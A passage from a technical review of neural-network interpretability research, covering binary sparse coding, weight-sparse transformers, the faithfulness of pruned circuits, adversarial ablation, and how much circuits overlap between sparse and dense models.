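The same problem arises in models trained to describe another network, where it can lead to misdescription. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, forced latents to be 0 or 1, mostly in transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but predict a layer's output from its input. They hoped to remove the weak activations that explanations often fail to cover. The average latent did become easier to explain, but the transcoders reconstructed less accurately, and some latents became active extremely often and were hard to interpret. In one layer of a small language model, the most frequently active binary latent was active on over half of all tokens, while no graded latent exceeded 10%.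 When each latent's score was weighted by how often it was active, the graded transcoders scored slightly higher.

Quirke and colleagues call their main result negative, and they suspect that information once held in weak activations had moved into the busy latents. This is a plausible case of displacement, although they did not trace the information. In a single run on a larger model, the binary latents scored better even after the adjustment for activity. Cho, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, also report that rounding latents to one bit loses information. They recover some of it by combining several bits into one graded value, but a single bit then no longer has a meaning of its own.

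### Near-binary weights in a student-behaviour detector

Penalties can also push weights to an on or off state. In *A Constraints-Based Approach to Fully Interpretable Neural Networks for Detecting Learner Behaviors*, Pinto and Paquette (2025) trained a small network to detect "gaming the system", or getting through exercises by guessing or extracting answers from hints. The data came from 59 students using an algebra tutor. Each of the network's 2,048 filters is a pattern of features over three consecutive actions, such as a request for help followed by two similar wrong answers.

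One penalty adds |w² − w| for each weight w. This term is zero when w is 0 or 1 and reaches 0.25 halfway between. Three other penalties discourage patterns that include many features in one action, two types of submission in one action, or features that cannot occur together. The architecture also imposes a hard constraint that the trained network flags a sequence only if at least one filter matches it completely.

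After removing duplicates and weak filters, Pinto and Paquette kept 132 patterns. On new data these reached a kappa of 0.319, where 0 is chance agreement with the human labels and 1 is perfect agreement. Thirteen patterns written with a human expert had scored 0.330 on the same test data. As with the lasso on house prices, very different lists gave similar accuracy. The network had learned none of the expert's patterns, and its own were much more complicated, averaging 12 features compared with about 5 for the expert's.

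Pinto and Paquette suggest that the constraints may have been too restrictive. They also take the test score as a sign that the network did not overfit. That seems too generous, since the network's kappa was 0.541 on the training data. Some of the 132 patterns probably reflect chance features of the training data.

The explanations are faithful to the network by construction, because the matching filter is the whole reason for a positive answer. It isn't known whether people can use them. Pinto and Paquette planned to ask people to predict the network's output from an explanation, and to say which change to the input would reverse it, but had not yet run either test. They also left studying how each constraint affects accuracy and interpretability to future work, so it isn't clear which constraints shaped the patterns.

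Training also stalled after a while because the gradients vanished, so Pinto and Paquette had to restart it at regular intervals, for 50 rounds in all. They switched off individual constraints and traced the problem to the combination of the binary penalty and the nearly flat matching function.

### When gradients miss what a network depends on

Flat units can also make measurements of a finished network misleading. In *Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks*, Nayebi and Ganguli (2017) applied a saturation penalty to every layer of networks that classify handwritten digits, to protect them against adversarial examples, which are images altered slightly to cause a mistake. The usual attack computes the gradient, or how fast the error changes with each pixel, and shifts every pixel in the direction that increases the error. Under this attack, the accuracy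 of an ordinary network with sigmoid units, whose outputs run from 0 to 1, fell from 97.6% to 0%, while the saturated version's fell only from 97.0% to 94.4%. Nayebi and Ganguli concluded that saturated networks respond to very few directions of change in the input.

Brendel and Bethge (2017), in *Comment on "Biologically inspired protection of deep networks from adversarial attacks"*, trained their own saturated networks and found another explanation. Over 98% of the gradient's entries were exactly zero, and the rest were about sixteen orders of magnitude smaller than in an ordinary network, so the attack changed no pixels in most images.

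The cause is rounding. At an input of 20, a sigmoid's output differs from 1 by about two billionths, which single-precision arithmetic rounds away, so the computed slope is zero. Halving the input to 10 lowers the output only to 0.99995 but makes the slope large enough to compute. Brendel and Bethge scaled down the inputs to the sigmoids to get a usable gradient, then tested the resulting images on the original saturated network. For ReLU networks, they scaled down the final layer instead.

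| Network | Accuracy on normal images | After the usual attack | After the attack with usable gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, ordinary | 98% | 2.5% | – |
| Sigmoid, saturated | 97.2% | 96.6% | 1.7% |
| ReLU, ordinary | 98.7% | 0.2% | – |
| ReLU, saturated | 98.1% | 98.0% | 8.4% |

The saturated networks were still sensitive to small changes in the pixels, but the gradient did not show this. Brendel and Bethge did not have the original code, so they could not be certain that the same attack would defeat Nayebi and Ganguli's own networks. *And/or trade-off in artificial neurons* (2021) accepts their explanation.

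Interpretability researchers often use gradients to estimate which inputs or units matter. In a saturated network, such an estimate could make an essential unit look irrelevant and the network seem simpler than it is. Switching the unit from on to off and measuring the change in the output avoids this problem because it doesn't rely on the gradient.

Nayebi and Ganguli also compared the activations for pairs of images, a test that does not rely on gradients. Different digits were much further apart in the saturated network than in the ordinary one, at every layer. The penalty had therefore changed the representations while accuracy stayed nearly the same. Part of that difference is automatic, because activations of 0 and 1 are further apart than activations of 0.4 and 0.6, even if they carry the same information.

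## Transformers trained with almost all weights at zero

Gao and colleagues trained small language models under a hard constraint that left as few as one weight in a thousand nonzero, then searched each trained model for the circuit behind one behaviour at a time. The constraint may change what the model computes, and the search may misdescribe the trained model because it has its own sparsity penalty.

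### Keeping one weight in a thousand

The models are transformers similar to GPT-2, most with eight layers, that predict the next token of Python code. After each update, the training procedure sets all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. The models start dense, and the number of weights kept falls gradually over the first half of training. A weight at zero still receives updates and can become nonzero again if one of them makes it large enough.

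Activations are also mildly sparse, because the model keeps only the quarter of values furthest from zero wherever a component reads or writes. Some activation sparsity gave a better trade-off between capability and circuit size, but too much made it worse. One part of the model is deliberately dense. It is a table of about four million numbers that adjusts each prediction according to the last token. The table is easy to interpret, and it means the sparse weights don't have to store which tokens usually follow which.

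A neuron with only a few connections cannot read a concept spread over hundreds of values, so the constraint encourages the model to represent each concept with few values. It also removes interference, the unhelpful connections that arise in a dense model when features share neurons. A short forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, gives this as the main advantage over other ways of simplifying circuits.

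Sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar capability. Graphics processors multiply full blocks of numbers quickly, and zeros scattered through a block save them little work. Gao and colleagues therefore don't expect anyone to build leading models this way. They hope instead to train a fully interpretable model of moderate size, perhaps as capable as GPT-3, and learn from it what to look for in dense models.

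### Searching for a circuit

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks, each a choice between two ways of continuing a piece of Python. In one, the model has to close a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. In another, it has to follow a variable's name with ".add" if the variable holds a set, or with "+=" if it holds a string.

Each layer of a transformer reads from a shared list of numbers, called the residual stream, and adds its results back to the list. Each entry in the list is called a channel. A circuit's nodes are individual neurons, attention values, and reads or writes of a channel. Its edges are the nonzero weights that connect them.

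For each task, the search gives every node a switch. A node that is off outputs its average activation over the training text, whatever the input. The model's weights stay fixed, and the search adjusts the switches to minimise

task loss + λ · (number of nodes switched on)

This is the objective from the first section, applied to switches instead of weights. Flipping a switch changes the loss abruptly, so the search treats the switch as a smooth curve when it computes gradients. The same switches apply to every prompt and every position in the text. Gao and colleagues mostly compare circuits at a task loss of 0.15, which means a probability of about 86% for the correct continuation.

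The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges. An early layer computes two values at the opening mark, one for whether a quotation mark is there and one for which kind it is. A later attention layer uses the first value to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string. OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, describes these connections as sufficient and necessary for the task.

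### Circuits 16 times smaller

Gao and colleagues compared a sparse and a dense model with the same pretraining loss, so the two models predicted Python about equally well overall. The sparse model's circuits were roughly 16 times smaller, averaged over the tasks. Wider sparse models with the same number of nonzero weights predicted better and had smaller circuits. But keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights is still difficult.

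The figure of 16 counts edges, which somewhat favours sparse models. In a dense model, ten neurons that read from ten channels have 100 edges, since no weight is exactly zero. The same 20 nodes in a sparse model might have only ten edges. A circuit with fewer edges is easier to understand, so the count is a reasonable measure of interpretability. But a dense model could use as few nodes for a task as a sparse one and still have many more edges.

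The figure also depends on whether the search found the right circuits in both models. If it left out parts that the models use, both circuits are larger than they seem, and the ratio between them could be different.

### A circuit that counts brackets

In the bracket task, the model has to end a flat list with "]" and a nested list with "]]". Gao and colleagues spent about a day working out how the pruned circuit does this:

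1. The token for an open bracket writes to three channels, which mark its position.
2. An attention layer spreads its attention almost evenly over the text so far. It therefore computes the average of the bracket signal and writes that average to a single channel, as a measure of nesting depth.
3. A later attention layer compares the depth with a threshold. If the depth is above it, the layer raises the probability of "]]".

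The average is a poor way to count open brackets because it also depends on the length of the text. Suppose the threshold is 0.1. In 16 tokens, a nested list with two open brackets has an average of 0.125, and a flat list with one has an average of 0.0625, so the circuit classifies both correctly. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, and the circuit classifies it as flat. If a six-token comment with two unmatched open brackets is placed before the flat list, the average rises to 3/22, or about 0.14, and the circuit classifies the list as nested.

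Gao and colleagues tried both tricks. Unmatched brackets in a code comment made the model close a flat list with "]]". On long nested lists, the model wrongly predicted "]", even with all its nodes switched on, and the failures tracked the depth channel's activation. This is stronger evidence than the ablation tests because the full model made the mistakes that the description predicted on new inputs. The averaging is therefore not just an artifact of the search removing other parts.

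The diagram of this circuit shows 7 nodes and 4 edges, but the channels involved have 283 edges to the rest of the network. Gao and colleagues also left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, with another 1,217 edges, because they judged them redundant. They checked one of these simplifications by replacing a later layer's contribution to the depth channel with a rescaled copy of the earlier layer's. This raised the pretraining loss by 0.0007, whereas removing the contribution raised it by 0.004, so the later layer mostly amplifies an existing signal.

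### Do dense models count in the same way?

Dense models of similar capability also failed on long lists. Gao and colleagues take this as a sign that the weakness is not limited to sparse models. If the dense models used a method that didn't involve averages, there would be less reason to expect them to fail on long lists.

The shared failure is evidence for a shared algorithm, but not proof, because other methods could also fail on long nested lists. A dense model might attend directly to the open brackets instead of evenly to everything. Attention weights add up to 1, so as a list grows, its other tokens can take a larger share and weaken the signal from the brackets, even though no channel holds an average depth. Long nested lists may also be rare in the training text, in which case any model trained on it might handle them badly.

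If the dense models also average, unmatched brackets in a comment should cause them to make mistakes, and their errors should depend on the proportion of open brackets, not just on length. To test this further, researchers could look for a direction in a dense model's activations that tracks this proportion, change the activation along it, and see whether the model closes the list differently.

Gao and colleagues also offer what they call preliminary evidence. Sparse and dense models have difficulty predicting largely the same tokens, and the correlation is about as high as between dense models trained from different random seeds. This shows that the constraint does not give a model unusual strengths and weaknesses, but it is little evidence about which algorithms the models use, because the name of a new variable is hard to predict by any method and a closing bracket is often easy. In modular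 addition, the clock and pizza networks both answered every unseen pair correctly but used different algorithms.

### Bridges to a dense model

Gao and colleagues also trained sparse models to correspond to an existing dense model. They connected the two with bridges, one before each attention layer and one before each layer of neurons. Each bridge has an encoder, which translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's, and a decoder, which translates them back. The bridge resembles a sparse autoencoder whose latents are the sparse model's channels.

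The sparse model and the bridges train together, and the loss has several parts besides ordinary prediction error:

- The encoder should predict the sparse model's activations from the dense model's, and the decoder should do the reverse.
- If the dense model processes a text up to some layer and the sparse model takes over from there, the final prediction should match that of the dense model alone.
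- The same should hold if the sparse model starts and the dense model finishes.

Ideally, any mixture of layers from the two models would work. A four-layer model has eight blocks, counting attention and neurons separately, so two such models can be mixed in 2⁸ = 256 ways. Training covers only the mixtures that switch from one model to the other once.

If the bridges work, a change to one understandable channel in the sparse model should translate into a meaningful change in the dense one. Gao and colleagues tested this on two tasks. In the first, they found a channel in the sparse model that distinguishes single from double quotation marks. They gave the models a string that opened with a double mark, computed how much the channel would change if the mark were single, and used the bridge to convert that difference into a change to the dense model's activations. As they strengthened this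 change, the dense model's probability of closing the string with a single mark rose steeply.

The second test used a channel that is strongly negative on lines beginning with "if", "while" or "except", which should end in a colon. The prompt was code ending in "return True", a line that should not end in a colon. Setting the channel to its value for "while True" made the dense model more likely to add one, but the effect was weaker. Gao and colleagues describe this as partly editing the dense model's representation of how the line should end.

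These tests show that the bridges can find directions that affect the dense model's output. They do not show that separately trained sparse and dense models arrive at the same circuits, because this sparse model's training rewarded matching the dense one. Each test also changed only a single channel, not a whole circuit. The dense model must represent the kind of quotation mark somewhere to close a string correctly, and a bridge could find that representation even if the two models compute it differently.

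The bridged sparse model is in effect a description of the dense model, so if its algorithm is tidier than the dense model's, the description is wrong.

### Circuits for a nonsense task

Drori (2026), in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on three tasks, using two-layer models trained on simple stories. The first task was to predict the pronoun in sentences like "when leo ran to the beach, he". The second was to predict a pronoun matching the first of two names, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him". The third was to choose between a full stop and a question mark.

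On both pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the third task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. Drori counted nodes, so the advantage of sparse models doesn't come only from counting edges. However, the models had different numbers of nonzero weights, which makes this a looser comparison than the original.

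Drori then tested whether the circuits matched the models they came from. One test replaced the pronoun task with a nonsense task, in which the sentence had to continue with "is" after a male name and "when" after a female name, as in "when leo went to the woods, is". No model had learned to do this, but the search still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it with over 95% accuracy. The real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes to reach a similar loss. The difference is somewhat reassuring, as Drori says, but 30 nodes is still very few for a behaviour the model doesn't have.

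The search succeeds partly because choosing which nodes to remove is a powerful form of training. There are more than 10⁸⁷ ways to keep 30 nodes from a model with 10,000, and some of these will turn a difference between male and female names into almost any difference in output. Drori cites earlier work in which similar masks gave good results on image tasks even when the network's weights were random. The search also succeeds because its objective rewards correct answers rather than answers that match the model's. An objective that rewarded matching the model's outputs would not favor the nonsense circuit, although the search could still find a circuit that produces those outputs by a different computation from the model's.

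Circuits for the real tasks had faults too. In the full model, one attention head attended strongly from the end of the sentence to the name, but in the pruned circuit it attended evenly to every token because pruning had removed all the nodes that direct its attention. The circuit still worked because the nodes it kept were active on names and hardly anywhere else. Someone who studied only the circuit would miss how the full model finds the name.

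Some nodes had a different role after pruning. One was active on male names in the full model but on female names in the circuit, with the opposite sign. Another distinguished questions from statements in the circuit, but its activation at the end of a sentence did not distinguish them in the full model.

Such errors affected predictions in the pronoun task with two names. Drori searched for circuits using only sentences in which the two names had opposite genders. On those sentences, a circuit gets the right answer whether it matches the pronoun to the first name's gender or chooses the opposite of the second name's. The two rules give different answers when the names have the same gender. The full model got such sentences right 81% of the time, so it could not have been relying on the second rule. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starts and kept the 77 circuits that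 performed well enough on the original sentences. Many of them gave almost no probability to the right pronoun when the names had the same gender, so selection was unstable here too.

### A fault in the pruning

Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed. The results give little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is promising. The models may well contain simple circuits that the search fails to identify. The nonsense circuit is an error in describing a sparse model, not evidence of how sparse training changed the model.

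The criticism may apply less strongly to the circuits that Gao and colleagues describe. Drori set removed nodes to zero instead of to their averages because this gave smaller circuits, but in hindsight thinks averages might have given more faithful ones, at about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. A commenter on Drori's post reported that averages gave smaller circuits in other experiments. Gao and colleagues also checked their chosen circuits by hand, and used the bracket circuit to predict errors that the full model then made. The figure of 16, which is based on average circuit size over all 20 tasks, has no such support, so the criticism applies more strongly to it than to the bracket circuit. Drori suggests checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits under a better pruning method.

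Gao and colleagues also describe a stricter test, in which the nodes outside a circuit take values from other, randomly chosen texts instead of their averages. In early experiments, this test was much harder for circuits to pass.

Normalisation may be one reason small circuits do so well. Just before the final prediction, the model rescales its activations to a standard size. With most nodes removed, the activations are smaller, so rescaling magnifies what is left. A few nodes that each slightly favour the right answer can then determine the prediction. When Drori fixed the scaling at its values in the full model, the circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. But this did not reliably make them more faithful. Circuits from one model did better on names of the same gender, while those from a smaller model did worse.

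### Letting an adversary choose what to remove

The ordinary search removes everything outside the circuit at once. If some of those parts push the output away from the right answer, removing them makes the circuit look better than the full model. One suggested remedy is to remove only some of the outside parts, chosen at random or by a second, adversarial search for removals that make the circuit fail.

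Suppose a model chooses between "her" and "his" by adding up contributions, and a positive total favours "her". One large node adds 3. Forty small nodes add 0.1 each and sixty subtract 0.1 each, so the full model's total is 1, which gives "her" a probability of 73%. The large node alone gives 3, or 95%, so the ordinary search would return a circuit with just that node. If each small node then stays in with a probability of one half, the total is usually near 2, and the circuit still seems to work. But an adversary can keep only the sixty small nodes that favour "his" alongside the large node, which lowers the total to −3 and the probability to 5%. To guarantee a total of at least 1, the circuit needs the large node and all forty small nodes that favour "her".

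Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, found a similar pattern in an ordinary dense language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into simple parts that add up to the originals. In the sentence "The princess lost her crown", the full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586. They searched for the parts responsible for this prediction in three ways.

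| Removal during the search | Parts kept | Probability of "her" without the other parts | Probability when an adversary chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All other parts | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| Random choice | 14 | – | below 0.0005 |
| Random and adversarial choice | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

Some of the six parts carry the information that a princess is female, and the others respond to "lost" and favour a pronoun. They even give the right answer for "The lady lost her crown". The adversary's result shows that many other parts also affect the prediction, so the six are a less complete explanation than they look. Random removal did no better, so the adversary seems to be essential. Even the 150 parts are incomplete, because the adversary could still push the probability below the full model's.

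The ordinary test can also miss a whole layer. In another example, where the model had to close an angle bracket, removing the relevant parts of one attention layer from the full model reduced the probability of the right answer from 0.547 to 0.015. When Bushnaq and colleagues removed the same parts from their circuit and left out everything outside it, the probability stayed close to 1. With the adversary, it fell to 0.021, much as in the full model.

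An adversary can be too strict. Even if the hundred small contributions in the example above were only noise, it could select the sixty harmful ones and break an otherwise accurate circuit. A commenter on Drori's post who works on this method therefore recommends making the adversary choose one pattern of removal for a whole batch of texts, so that it cannot exploit the noise in each text separately.

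Bushnaq and colleagues think the same problem affects much of the research on finding circuits. Their examples come from a dense model, so it isn't known how much the circuits in weight-sparse models would grow under this test, or whether those in dense models would grow more. If both grew by the same factor, sparse models would keep their advantage.

### Explaining single weights

One way to study sparse models without this kind of pruning is to remove a single weight and keep the rest. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, did this for a sample of nonzero weights in four models. They recorded where in a text each removal changed the model's predictions most and gave those passages to a language model, which wrote short rules for when the weight matters, such as "the current token is 'import' or 'from'".

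They then tested each rule by putting the weight back only where the rule applied. If the rule was good, this should undo at least 75% of the damage from removing the weight, while putting it back everywhere else instead should undo at most 25%. A rule could apply to no more than half of all tokens, so a rule that always applied did not count as an explanation.

The table shows how many weights had a rule that passed on new text. The strict test used ten separate text samples and required the average score to be reliably high.

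| Model | One new sample | Strict test |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, from Gao and colleagues | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, from Drori | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Dense, from Drori | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Dense, Pythia-70m | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for sparse models, which matches neither column. By any of these figures, most nonzero weights have no such explanation, although the share that do is higher among the weights that affect predictions most. The gap between sparse and dense models is much more reliable than the percentages, because using a different language model to write the rules changed some rates by up to 30 percentage points but did not change the models' ranking.

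Looking at individual weights can add detail that a neuron's label leaves out. One neuron in the model from Gao and colleagues was active mainly on numbers. Its nine incoming weights had different rules, some for one-digit numbers and others for two- or three-digit numbers.

The rules are limited to patterns in nearby tokens, so the method can miss weights with a clear purpose. For one weight involved in closing strings, the best rule that looked only at the current token scored −0.98 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A rule that could also look back over the previous eight tokens scored 0.83. The method cannot find rules that depend on meaning or on events much earlier in the text, so Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim regard their figures as a lower bound in that respect.

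The rules describe when a weight matters, such as after "import", but not what the model does with it there. All four models are small, and the new samples came from the same kind of text as the old ones, so the rules might fail on larger models or other kinds of text. Removing one weight at a time can also make a weight look unimportant when another can have the same effect.

These results do not rely on the pruning method that Drori criticised, and they support the claim that sparse training makes individual weights easier to interpret. They do not show that sparse training changes the algorithm. A dense model could use the same algorithm, averaging open brackets as the sparse one does, but spread the calculation over thousands of weights that also serve other purposes, so that no single weight would have a short explanation.

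## How far sparse and dense versions share their circuits

Researchers can test whether a penalty changed a model's computation by extracting circuits from a sparse model and a comparable dense one and measuring how much the circuits have in common. Draye and colleagues did this with language models, applying the penalty after ordinary training had finished. Sheng and Fu (2026), in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared*, trained separate dense and weight-sparse models from scratch.

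### Closing most attention connections

Draye and colleagues further trained GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and OLMo-7B, an open model with 7 billion, using the penalty on open attention gates and the loss ceiling described in the first section. A closed gate blocks a connection completely by multiplying its attention weight by zero.

The loss ceiling was 3.50 for GPT-2, whose original loss was 3.48, and 2.29 for OLMo, whose original loss was 2.25. Both models ended within 0.01 of their ceilings. By then GPT-2 used 0.22% of its attention connections and OLMo used 0.44%. On texts of 64 tokens, the length used for GPT-2, these percentages amount to fewer than ten open connections per head, so a given head copies nothing at most positions.

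To find the circuits, components were ranked by how much the output changed when each one's activation alone was replaced with its value from a prompt with a different right answer. Each circuit consists of the top-ranked components needed to account for 90% of the model's preference for the right answer. On a task that required the model to finish copying a string of letters, the sparse GPT-2 needed 9 attention heads and the original needed 61. On the other tasks, which included finding who receives something in a sentence, the sparse versions of the two models had circuits with 1.4 to 4.5 times fewer heads and 5.4 to 97 times fewer connections than the originals.

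Draye and colleagues take their results as a sign that much of the computation in attention is redundant. Their results show that a model can work without most of its connections after further training, but the original model may still have used those connections before training penalized them.

### How much of GPT-2's circuits survived

After GPT-2 was trained to be sparse, between 40% and 50% of its most important attention heads were the same as before on two tasks: working out who receives something in a sentence and naming a year later than a given one.

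That figure is hard to judge because Draye and colleagues give neither the number of heads they compared nor the overlap expected by chance. GPT-2 has 144 heads, so two random sets of 10 would share about 7% of their members, but two random sets of 61 would share about 42%. If the sets were small, the overlap shows that half of the important heads survived, but it could be mostly chance if the sets were as large as the dense copying circuit.

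For individual connections, they did include a chance level. They compared each sparse head's open connections with an equal number of the strongest connections in the same head of the original. About 5% to 10% coincided, compared with 2% to 5% when they paired heads at random. Pairing heads by index is reasonable here because both versions of GPT-2 started from the same weights.

Some of the lost connections may not have mattered much. In the later layers of the original GPT-2, heads put much of their attention on the first token, and many researchers think they do this when they have nothing useful to copy. The sparse version puts almost no attention on that token from about the middle layers on. The original's strongest connections would include many to the first token, so the overlap could be low even if the sparse model had kept most of the connections that carry useful information.

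Draye and colleagues want this reorganisation, because they think dense models often spread a behaviour over too many components to interpret. But it is a problem for someone who wants to explain the original GPT-2, because a good account of the sparse circuit could describe heads and connections that the original hardly used.

It also isn't clear how much of the reorganisation the penalty caused. The sparse GPT-2 had 1.2 million further training steps, on much shorter texts than GPT-2 originally learned from, and that alone could have changed which heads mattered. Training GPT-2 for equally long without the penalty, then comparing its circuits with the original's, would help separate the two effects. The penalty would explain most of the change if this model kept 95% of the original's important heads, but little if it kept only half, as the sparse model did. Draye and colleagues trained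 a dense control in a separate experiment on Llama 3.2 1B, but they didn't compare its circuits. They compared only its loss and its accuracy at finding facts in long texts, which was 91.8%, against 91.9% for the sparse version.

### Proof steps with known rules

Sheng and Fu used a task whose rules they wrote themselves. Their models predicted the next step of short proofs in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. For example, given proofs of p and q, the model might have to prove "(p and q) or r". It should choose the left side of the "or" and combine the two proofs it has. Four kinds of problem needed only one rule, and five needed more than one. The names of the statements varied, and the problems included irrelevant premises.

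They trained transformers with about 416 million parameters, first by supervised learning and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers. They held 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 90% of the weights at zero and used three random seeds at each level. This sparsity is mild compared with that of Gao and colleagues' models, in which as few as one weight in a thousand was nonzero. The main comparison is between a dense and a 75%-sparse model after both stages of training.

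Sheng and Fu measured overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of items that two sets share divided by the number that appear in either. Two sets of ten with five items in common have an index of 5/15, or 0.33, although half of each set is in the other. Sets of unequal size score low even when one contains the other. If all 9 heads in the sparse copying circuit of Draye and colleagues were among the dense model's 61, the index would be only 9/61, or 0.15. Sheng and Fu avoided this problem by comparing the ten highest-scoring items from each circuit. But one of their extraction methods kept about 42,000 components on average, so the top ten may be a small part of the computation.

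One kind of item was a group of connections in the same layer that join the same two types of component and have the same relation to the circuits for the simpler problems. On problems that both models solved, the overlap between the dense and sparse circuits' groups was 0.163, hardly more than the 0.155 given by random choices that favoured the higher-scoring groups.

### Agreement produced by ties

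When Sheng and Fu compared attention heads instead of groups, the overlap between the models' important heads was 0.666, but most of it came from the way their program broke ties. They had scored each head by counting the selected connections that pass through it, and many heads had the same count. The program took tied heads in numerical order in both models. When they broke the ties at random, the overlap fell to 0.028.

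For example, if the same 200 heads tie for first place in both models, taking the first ten in numerical order gives identical sets and an overlap of 1. Drawing ten at random for each model gives an average overlap of about 0.03, so the high figure came mostly from the numbering.

Overlap was also low when the scores had no ties. Sheng and Fu ablated each head separately and ranked the heads by how much the loss changed. The ten highest-ranked heads in the dense and sparse models had an average overlap of 0.006, compared with 0.005 for heads chosen at random.

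This is still weak evidence that the models work differently. In a model trained from scratch, a head's number within its layer is arbitrary. If we swapped heads 5 and 90 together with all their weights, the model would compute the same thing, but a comparison by number would count both heads as changed. Comparing groups of connections avoids this problem because the groups do not depend on the numbering within a layer.

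Attention heads can also be matched by their attention patterns. Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, trained up to 50 copies of the same dense model from different seeds. For each head in one copy, they found the head with the most similar attention pattern in the same layer of another copy. In one eight-layer model, the average similarity of these best matches was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Separately trained models therefore differ even without an interpretability penalty, most of all in the middle layers.

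### How much do two dense models share?

To judge whether a penalty changed a model's circuits, we need to know how much circuits differ between dense models trained from different seeds. Suppose the circuits of a sparse and a dense model have an overlap of 0.2. If two dense models also have an overlap of 0.2, the penalty may not have changed anything. If two dense models have an overlap of 0.8, the sparse model has changed far more than a new seed would explain. If the overlap between pairs of dense models ranges from 0.1 to 0.8, a single comparison with a sparse model is weak evidence either way.

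The table gives the overlap on problems that the models solved. It also gives the overlap expected from random choice for Sheng and Fu's groups of connections. Draye and colleagues do not report this baseline.

| Models compared | Number of pairs | Overlap | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense and dense | 3 | 0.363 | – |
| Dense and 25% sparse | 1 | 0.287 | 0.215 |
| Dense and 50% sparse | 1 | 0.326 | 0.186 |
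| Dense and 75% sparse | 1 | 0.163 | 0.155 |
| Dense and 90% sparse | 1 | 0.167 | 0.109 |
| 75% sparse and 75% sparse | 3 | 0.549 | – |
| 90% sparse and 90% sparse | 3 | 0.381 | – |

An index of 0.363 means that two dense models share only about five of their top ten groups, so much of the difference between a dense and a sparse model is probably due to the seed. The sparse model's overlap with a dense model is close to that baseline at 25% and 50% sparsity, but less than half of it at 75% and 90%. This is the best evidence here that strong weight sparsity changes which parts of a model matter, beyond the effect of the seed.

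However, this result rests on one pair of models at each sparsity level, and we do not know how much the three dense pairs differed from one another. The chance levels also vary from row to row. Relative to chance, the 90%-sparse model is closer to the dense one than the 75%-sparse model is, but we would expect the opposite if the effect simply grew with sparsity.

Sparse models can have fewer groups to choose from, which makes two top tens more likely to overlap by chance. The figure of 0.549 for two 75%-sparse models therefore doesn't necessarily show that sparse training leads more reliably to the same circuit. When Sheng and Fu extracted circuits twice from the same 75%-sparse model, the overlap was about 0.8, but random choice would have given about 0.76, compared with about 0.6 in the dense model.

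Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, found a similar problem in the weight-sparse models of Gao and colleagues. As the models became sparser, circuits for differently worded prompts on the same task overlapped more. Overlap increased by a comparable amount between circuits for two unrelated tasks, choosing a quotation mark and choosing between "else" and "elif". The greater overlap within a task could mean that the models had settled on one general method, but the sparser models may instead be reusing their few components for everything.

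Other training settings affect the baseline too. Bali and colleagues found that weight decay made attention heads more consistent across seeds in their deeper models, and barely changed how well those models predicted text. A dense baseline should therefore use the same weight decay as the sparse model. Even then, the baseline shows only what one ordinary training setup produces, since no setup is neutral.

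### Several circuits in one network

Low overlap between two models' circuits is less informative when a single model can have more than one circuit for the same task. Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found two very different circuits for one task in a single copy of GPT-2. They searched for the circuit that works out who receives something in a sentence, then repeated the search with an added penalty for using any connection in the first circuit.

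The two circuits had 1,158 and 1,289 connections and shared 96, an overlap of 4.1%. Each gave the right answer every time with all other connections removed. Chen and colleagues describe the overlap as close to chance. By a rough calculation, it is about double what chance would give, since random sets of these sizes would share about 46 of the model's roughly 32,500 connections. Both circuits came from the same model, but someone who found the first in a dense model and the second in a sparse one might conclude that sparsity had replaced the algorithm.

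Chen and colleagues' results don't fully establish their conclusion that a model contains many mechanisms for the same task. When they removed the first circuit and kept everything else, accuracy fell to about 46%, even though all but 96 of the second circuit's connections remained and that circuit scores 100% alone. So either those 96 connections are crucial or the rest of the model interferes with the second circuit. If it interferes, the second circuit's accuracy in isolation is weak evidence of what it does in the full model. A search that rewards right answers can also build circuits for tasks a model never learned, as Drori showed with a nonsense task.

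The same thing happens in networks small enough to check completely, so a powerful search can't be the whole explanation. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained networks with two hidden layers of three neurons to report whether exactly one of two inputs is true. They tested every possible circuit and found many that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They also started from candidate algorithms and looked for neurons that behaved like each algorithm's intermediate steps, even when the researchers changed those steps. More than one algorithm passed in the same network. So a single network may have no unique circuit and, by these tests, no unique algorithm.

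The wording of the prompts also affects which circuit is found. Wu and colleagues extracted circuits from GPT-2 for making verbs agree with their subjects. The circuits fell into two groups by sentence pattern, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them. A comparison of a sparse and a dense model should therefore use the same prompts and search method for both, and repeat the search within each model.

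### Shared components and shared algorithms

Even a perfect measure of overlap would compare only components, but people usually want to know whether the models use the same algorithm. The modular addition networks of Nanda and colleagues, for example, used one algorithm with different frequencies. Conversely, two models could use the same heads to find the same words but then combine the information differently.

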